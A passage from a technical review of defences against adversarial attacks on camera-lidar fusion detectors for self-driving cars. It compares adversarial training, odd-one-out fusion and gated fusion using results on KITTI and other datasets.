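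Wang and colleagues conclude from the AVOD results that training on one sensor can make that sensor robust, but that protecting the whole detector requires joint training. This conclusion is more favourable to single-source training than the main part of their paper, where they concentrate on the YOLO detectors and call single-source training "surprisingly ineffective". They did not test worst-source training, so the conclusion does not cover it.

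### What Kim and Ghosh recommended

For random noise in a single source, Kim and Ghosh proposed TrainSSN and TrainSSNAlt, which corrupt one source at a time. They used noise in all sources only as a comparison, but Wang and colleagues inaccurately describe joint training as the remedy they proposed.

The confusion probably comes from Kim and Ghosh's appendix on attacks, where they conclude that, for a linear classifier, joint adversarial training is just as good when the sources are balanced. They ran no adversarial experiment on a detector, so the modest results of joint training on YOLO are not evidence against their proposal.

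An adversarial version of TrainSSN would be worst-source training, which uses whichever sensor's attack gives the higher loss. It would probably avoid the side effect, because if the detector became less robust to lidar attacks, the lidar loss would rise until it was the higher of the two and training would switch to it. Much would depend on the attack budgets, though. If moving lidar points by 0.3 m always raises the loss more than changing pixels by 2 colour levels, training never includes an attacked image and becomes single-source training on lidar.

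### Attacking three sources in turn

Yang and colleagues use a similar method as a baseline for their three-source KITTI detector. The baseline combines Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer with training on attacks against one source at a time. It resembles an adversarial TrainSSNAlt more than TrainSSN because it doesn't choose the source with the highest loss. The table compares its AP with that of undefended concatenation fusion at moderate difficulty on KITTI.

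| Class | Training | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Ordinary | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Cars | Single-source attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Pedestrians | Ordinary | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pedestrians | Single-source attacks | 64.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
| Cyclists | Ordinary | 87.7 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Cyclists | Single-source attacks | 80.0 | 13.9 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

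For cars, the defence lowered clean AP by 22 points and made camera attacks more effective. For pedestrians and cyclists, it improved every score under attack, but none rose above 25. It did better on the kitchen videos, where it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to between 6.6% and 12.0% without lowering clean accuracy. The poor result for cars may be due more to the latent ensemble layer, which can't adjust its weights from scene to scene, than to training on the sources in turn.

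For the film-review task, Yang and colleagues also trained a complete model, including its feature extractors, on attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Video attacked | Text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 61.2 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 |

The adversarially trained model was up to 13 points less accurate on clean data than on attacked data. An attacker can always leave the data unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be above the clean accuracy of 61.2%, and the higher scores overstate the model's robustness. The model may have learned to infer the true label from the perturbations, since an attack that raises the loss for that label depends on it. This is a clearer case of overfitting to the training attack than anything in the YOLO experiments.

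### Adversarial training with feature denoising

Tu and colleagues report the largest gains from adversarial training on a fusion detector. They trained MMF against their rooftop mesh, which appears in both the image and the lidar scan, so this was a form of joint training. They kept a single mesh throughout training and updated it five times for every detector update, because computing a new mesh for every batch would have taken too long.

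They also added feature denoising to the image branch. After each block of layers, an extra block averages the feature at every position with those at other positions, weighting similar ones more heavily. If an attack raises one of ten features from 2 to 8 and the rest stay at 2, their plain average is 2.6. Averaging can thus suppress isolated changes, though it may also blur small details.

The table shows how often the mesh succeeded on the XENITH dataset. An attack succeeds if it hides the car, creates a false box, or both.

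| Defence | Car hidden (%) | False box (%) | Either (%) | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 11.8 | 49.8 | 84.6 |
| JPEG compression | 43.2 | 9.5 | 49.6 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial training | 7.8 | At least 7.1 | 15.0 | About 84.1 |
| Adversarial training and denoising | 3.6 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 84.0 |

Adversarial training cut the attack's overall success rate from 49.8% to 15.0%, and adding denoising lowered it to 10.8%. Together they reduced clean AP by less than one point. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from the image, hardly helped. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because the mesh has to work from many angles and distances and so can't rely on fine detail.

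The full defence reduced the number of hidden cars by 92% but the number of false boxes by only 36%. Tu and colleagues explain that the false boxes come partly from matching image pixels to the wrong lidar points, which retraining the weights doesn't correct.

MMF probably did so much better than the YOLO detectors because its training attack was narrower. The mesh always sat on a car roof, so the detector could learn what to expect there while the rest of the scene stayed clean. This explanation fits the better results of car-box training, but the narrow attack also limits the defence. Tu and colleagues warn that adversarial training is specific to one type of attack and may not help against others. Their defence results are for a mesh optimised against both sensors, so they don't show how the trained detector would respond to separate PGD attacks on the camera or lidar.

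*SABER* (2025) provides evidence of the same problem in the opposite direction. It replaced 10% of the training data for BEVDet, a camera-only detector, with images altered by 20-step PGD and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. A virtual object optimised on the original BEVDet still greatly reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to an inserted object, although the training was light and a longer run might have done better.

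### Work up to 2026

There has been little follow-up on fusion detectors. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers on the safety of robots, self-driving cars and similar systems. Under robust training for multi-sensor perception, they list only the work of Wang and colleagues. They say Wang and colleagues proposed joint training to counter cross-source side effects, but they don't mention how small the gains were. A survey this broad may well have missed some papers on detectors.

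*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* likewise finds that defence research for self-driving cars has concentrated on single sensors. It recommends attack-aware training, among other measures, but notes that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and can fail against new attacks.

Worst-source training takes especially large amounts of compute because it needs a separate attack on every sensor for each batch. Yang and colleagues argue that adversarial training of a whole multi-sensor model may not be practical, and they propose keeping the feature extractors fixed and training only the fusion network. In their KITTI detector, this reduces the number of trained parameters from about 208 million to 7 million. The fixed extractors remain as easy to attack as before, so the fusion network has to detect when one of them is producing misleading features.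 Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and identified a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors.

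## Teaching the fusion layer to exclude the inconsistent sensor

To protect a detector whose feature extractors stay fixed, Yang and colleagues trained the fusion network to recognise and exclude features from one source that are inconsistent with those from the others. Their method, odd-one-out learning, needs at least three sources so that the network can identify the attacked one by comparing it with two clean ones that agree.

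### From three sets of features to one

In the KITTI detector, frozen extractors turn the camera image, the lidar depth map and the stereo depth map into features z₁, z₂ and z₃. A new fusion layer then works in three steps:

1. The odd-one-out network, o, reads all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities that add up to 1. Three are the probabilities that the camera, the lidar depth or the stereo depth is perturbed, and the last is the probability that everything is clean.
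2. Four small fusion networks run side by side. Three of them each omit one source, and e₄ uses all of them.
3. The layer adds up the four outputs, weighted by the probabilities.

For k sources, the result is

$$z_{\text{output}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o(z)_i\,e_i(z),$$

and the remaining layers turn it into boxes. The features form a grid over the image, and the layer computes separate probabilities for each position. In principle it could ignore the camera in one part of the scene and use it elsewhere.

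Suppose each source provides one score for the presence of a car at some position, and each fusion network averages the scores it receives. On clean data all three scores are 4. An attack on the image changes the camera's score to −20.

| Fusion network | Output | Weight if o is confident | Weight if o is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ (lidar, stereo) | 4 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| e₂ (camera, stereo) | −8 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
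| e₃ (camera, lidar) | −8 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| e₄ (all three) | −4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum | | 3.4 | −2.4 |

If the detector reports a car whenever the sum is positive, it finds the car in the first case and misses it in the second. But even a confident odd-one-out network leaves the camera some influence. If the attack could push the camera's score to −200, the sum would be −1.4 with the same confident weights, and the detector would miss the car. Using only the output with the highest probability would remove this influence, but a hard choice has no useful gradient, which makes the layer harder to train and to test with gradient attacks.

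### Losses and training

Training combines two losses. The detection loss rewards the odd-one-out network for naming the right source:

$$\ell_{\text{odd}}=-\log o(z)_{k+1}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log o(z_i^*,z_{-i})_i,$$

where $z_i^*$ stands for the features of source i under attack. If the network gives the attacked camera a probability of 0.94, the camera's term is 0.06, and at 0.40 it is 0.92. The task loss is the usual loss for boxes and classes, added up over the clean data and the attacks on each source.

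For each batch, the training program computes both losses on clean data. It then attacks each source in turn with ten-step PGD, aimed at the whole current detector, including the odd-one-out network, and adds the losses on the attacked data. It uses the total to update the odd-one-out network and the fusion network. The labels for the detection loss need no manual annotation, because they indicate which source the program attacked.

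This procedure trains only about 3.3% of the detector's parameters, but it saves less computation than that figure suggests. Each PGD step still needs a gradient through a frozen extractor, so three sources and ten steps take 30 gradient computations per batch. The trained share also depends on the model, and is about 65% in the model for the kitchen videos.

### Results on KITTI

The table shows AP at moderate difficulty under PGD with a budget of 16/256. The oracle rows come from models trained on only the two clean sources, so they show roughly what a detector could score if it always ignored the perturbed source.

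| Class | Model | Clean | Camera attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Gated fusion | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Cars | Odd-one-out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Cars | Oracle | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Pedestrians | Gated fusion | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Pedestrians | Odd-one-out | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Pedestrians | Oracle | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
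| Cyclists | Gated fusion | 84.6 | 56.0 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| Cyclists | Odd-one-out | 85.4 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 84.7 |
| Cyclists | Oracle | – | 86.4 | 85.3 | 87.4 |

The undefended detector's car AP was 14.3 or less under every attack. With odd-one-out fusion, car AP stayed above 85 and within about 5 points of the oracle. The defended model slightly beat the oracle on cyclists when lidar depth was attacked, so the oracle, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, isn't a strict one.

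The defence lowered clean car AP from 93.5 to 90.6. Over three splits of the validation data, the average was 92.8 without the defence and 91.3 with it. The defended model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7, so some of the loss may be due to chance.

The odd-one-out network correctly identified the attacked source 93.5% of the time for the camera, 98.2% for lidar depth and 98.0% for stereo depth, against 25% for random guessing. It also recognised 96.2% of clean inputs as clean. The 3.8% false-alarm rate does little harm here because any two sources are enough for a car AP above 90, but it would be too high for a system that warns the driver.

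To check that this selection matters, Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one. On KITTI, car AP fell to 17.9 with the camera attacked and below 2 with either depth map attacked, so the additional fusion networks gave almost no protection without the right weights. On the film-review task with sound attacked, however, the random version classified 74.5% of clips correctly, compared with 73.2% for the trained version and 56.9% for the undefended model. Most of the protection there must have come from training the fusion network on attacks.

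The method also worked less well on the kitchen videos, whose images, motion and sound overlap less. The odd-one-out network detected 73.4% of attacks on the images but also flagged a third of clean inputs as attacked. Accuracy under attack was 16.8% to 22.1%, compared with 21.9% to 25.6% for the oracle.

### Gated fusion and the latent ensemble baseline

Gated fusion also adjusts each source's influence from scene to scene. *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (2018) describes an earlier network that computes fusion weights from the camera and lidar inputs. The paper adds a second stage that weights whole groups of features. The aim was to cope with sensor failures. Yang and colleagues trained a gated model on their single-source attacks. Under these attacks it did far better than the undefended detector, and it lost only about 4 points of clean car AP.

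Odd-one-out fusion probably did better still for two reasons. Its detection loss trains it directly to identify the attacked source, while a gate is trained only through the attack's effect on the boxes. It also has a fusion network that never receives the attacked source, whereas a gate of 0.1 still lets through a tenth of a corrupted feature. No experiment changes only one of these, so we can't tell which matters more.

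The latent ensemble baseline's fixed fusion weights may explain why its car AP is only 3.95 when the camera is attacked. They don't explain its clean AP of 71.4, since undefended concatenation fusion also has fixed weights and its clean AP was 93.5. If the baseline could have reproduced the undefended model's solution, it would have gained 22 points on clean data and 10 under the camera attack, and lost only 5 or 6 under each of the other attacks.

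Training therefore seems to have reached a poor solution, possibly because the YOLO loss sums squared errors over many candidate boxes, so a few badly attacked scenes could outweigh all the clean ones. Yang and colleagues capped the size of the gradients when they trained their own defence on KITTI, but they list no training settings for the baselines. The same layer kept nearly all its clean accuracy on their other two tasks. The result is good evidence that this baseline failed, but weaker evidence that Kim and Ghosh's layer would fail with better training.

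### A tie between two sensors

Most of the detectors in the earlier experiments have only a camera and lidar. Suppose the camera shows no car at some position and lidar shows one. An attack on the image may have hidden a real car, or an attack on the point cloud may have created a false one. If both attacks can produce the same ordinary-looking data, the detector receives identical input in the two cases and must be wrong in one of them, however it is trained. Similarly, two copies of a message are enough to detect an error in one of them, but correcting it takes three.

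Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more sources for this reason or a similar one. The layer would still run with two, but the odd-one-out network would have no majority to rely on and could only use traces that an attack leaves in one sensor's features. Such traces may already help on KITTI. When the network compared only the boxes and confidence scores from each source, its detection rates were 4 to 8 points lower. The full features might contain traces of the attack, or just more context for the comparison.

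Even with three sources, the vote can exclude the wrong one. If an attack on KITTI's cameras corrupted both the image and the stereo depth map, and the two agreed, the vote would exclude lidar, the only clean source.

A designer with two sensors can at least choose which error to risk:

| Rule | Attack hides a real car from one sensor | Attack adds a false car to one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Report a car if either sensor detects one | Car reported | False car reported |
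| Report a car only if both detect one | Car missed | False car rejected |

If the detector reports every car that either sensor detects, an attacker can make the vehicle brake hard for nothing by fooling one sensor. Always trusting the same sensor isn't a general solution either, because the more vulnerable sensor differs between detectors. In the traffic-cone test by Cui and colleagues, BEVFusion was more vulnerable through lidar and DeepInteraction through the camera.

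Trusting the more confident sensor can fail even without an attacker. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three separate decoders, for camera, lidar and both together. Choosing between them by confidence gave a clean mAP of 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single joint decoder, because their confidence scores weren't on the same scale. An attacker could also raise the confidence of the attacked sensor.

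### Evidence that could break the tie

Radar is the obvious third sensor to add, as in *RAF* (2026), which combines camera, lidar and 4D radar for bad weather. But radar can only settle a disagreement between camera and lidar if the detector uses radar points that contradict one of them. A detector that discards radar points without a match in the image loses this benefit, because if an attack removes a car from the image, the detector discards the car's radar points too.

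Earlier frames could also help, since a real car doesn't vanish from one moment to the next. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) uses continuity over time to detect attacks that delay one sensor's data. Such attacks don't alter any pixels or points, but in a 2025 experiment that Li and colleagues summarise, delaying lidar by one frame lowered a detector's mAP by 88.5%. The defence detected delays in either sensor with an AUROC of about 0.95, meaning that a delayed sample got a higher suspicion score than a normal one about 95% of the time. This isn't evidence that it would detect PGD, which leaves the timing unchanged. An attacker who hides a car from the moment it comes into view also leaves no sudden disappearance to detect.

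Checking whether one sensor's data are physically plausible does not require the other sensor. A real car blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty shadow behind it, so lidar points where the shadow should be suggest that the car is fake. A simple geometric test could also catch points that PGD has moved off the paths of the laser pulses, unless the attack changes only each point's distance along its path, as the roof-point attack on MVX-Net did.

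Some attacks pass both kinds of check. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which alters only lidar data but keeps it consistent with the image. A frustum is the widening region of space that a camera sees through an object's 2D box. If a real car is 30 m ahead, the attacker can add points 15 m ahead in the same direction, and the image still shows a car in that direction. Three published defences, including one that looks for lidar shadows, failed to detect the attack. Comparing apparent size with distance might help in this example, because a car at 15 m should look twice as large as one at 30 m.

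Consistency checks are weaker still against an attacker who can target both sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) presents an attack that makes the same false object appear in both camera and lidar data. This goes beyond the single-source problem, but it means agreement between sensors doesn't prove that an object is real.

### Attacking the selection itself

A defence that chooses between sensors gives the attacker a second target, the choice. The PGD attacks by Yang and colleagues are adaptive, in that they use gradients through the odd-one-out network as well as the detector. Their objective, however, is only the detector's loss. A stronger attack on source i could also try to make the network suspect a different source, j:

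$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f(x_i+\delta,x_{-i}),y\big)+\lambda\log o(z)_j,\qquad j\neq i,$$

where z includes the features of the attacked input and λ sets how much the choice counts. With j = k + 1, the attacked source passes as clean. Blaming another source can be worse for the detector. In the car example, if the network gives "all clean" a weight of 0.94 and the rest 0.02 each, the sum is −4.0. If it gives the 0.94 to "lidar is perturbed", the sum is −7.7, because the layer then leaves out a clean source and keeps the attacked one.

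The added term would also help when the odd-one-out network is very confident, because its output then barely responds to small changes. The slope of a two-way probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. With so small a slope, ordinary PGD may fail to change the network's choice even when a perturbation that would change it exists. Attacking the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities avoids this problem.

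Further tests on the kitchen videos provide some reassurance that PGD wasn't failing because of poor gradients. If it were, attacks computed on another model might do more damage than white-box ones, but they did less. With the images attacked, accuracy was 24.5% under transfer and 16.8% under white-box PGD. Yang and colleagues also attacked the extracted features directly and tried to force specific wrong answers, and the defence retained at least 17.5% accuracy in every case. The clean accuracies differ slightly between these experiments, which suggests that they retrained the models for each attack. If so, the tests don't show whether a defence trained on one attack resists another.

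None of these additional attacks was run on KITTI, where the evidence for the defence is strongest. A harder test on KITTI would use the objective above with more PGD steps and several random starts. It would also vary the perturbation budget, since a smaller perturbation might be harder to detect and still do damage. Training always perturbed the whole input, so patches on single cars and added or deleted lidar points would also be worth testing.

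### Routing and cleaning in later methods

MoME, the detector that Park, Kim and colleagues built from their three decoders, uses a trained router to choose between them instead of choosing by confidence. The router's inputs are the camera and lidar features near each candidate object. Its training resembles odd-one-out learning, but with missing data instead of attacks. After training the decoders, the team froze them and trained the router on scenes of which a third had no camera data, a third had no lidar data, and the rest had both. The labels specified the lidar decoder when the camera was missing and the camera decoder when lidar was missing.

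With a missing sensor there is no tie to break, because an empty input shows which sensor has failed. The share of candidates sent to each decoder, in per cent, shows how much the router depends on this:

| Condition | Camera and lidar | Lidar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Lidar missing | 8 | 0 | 92 |
| Camera missing | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Simulated mud on the images | 81 | 15 | 4 |
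| Fog | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Night | 99 | 0 | 1 |

MoME's router almost always avoids a missing sensor but hardly reacts to fog or darkness. It would probably treat an image with invisible changes as clean and send the candidates to the joint decoder, where the altered features can harm detection. Park, Kim and colleagues tested MoME on sensor failures and bad weather but not on gradient attacks. An attacker could also alter the image to make the router choose the camera decoder, which would exclude the clean lidar data.

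*FDSNet* measures how much the sensors' features disagree and uses the score to choose the stage at which to combine them. It is meant for misaligned or noisy sensors rather than optimised attacks, and a disagreement score alone doesn't identify the faulty sensor. After tests with blurred images and altered radar points, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* recommends that future detectors estimate each sensor's reliability, check for consistency and fall back on one sensor when the other is badly degraded, but it doesn't test these proposals.

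*A robust multi-sensor fusion model against adversarial patch attack* (El-Fatyany, 2026) cleans each sensor's data separately before fusion. This avoids the tie because it doesn't rely on a vote between sensors. According to Li and colleagues, the defence targets adversarial patches on one sensor and uses the nuScenes and KITTI datasets, which makes it closer to the single-source attack problem than MoME is. Their survey doesn't mention PGD on the whole input or an attacker who knows about the cleaning step. Such an attacker would optimise the patch through that step, or through an approximation of it if it has no useful gradient, so that what remains after cleaning still misleads the detector.
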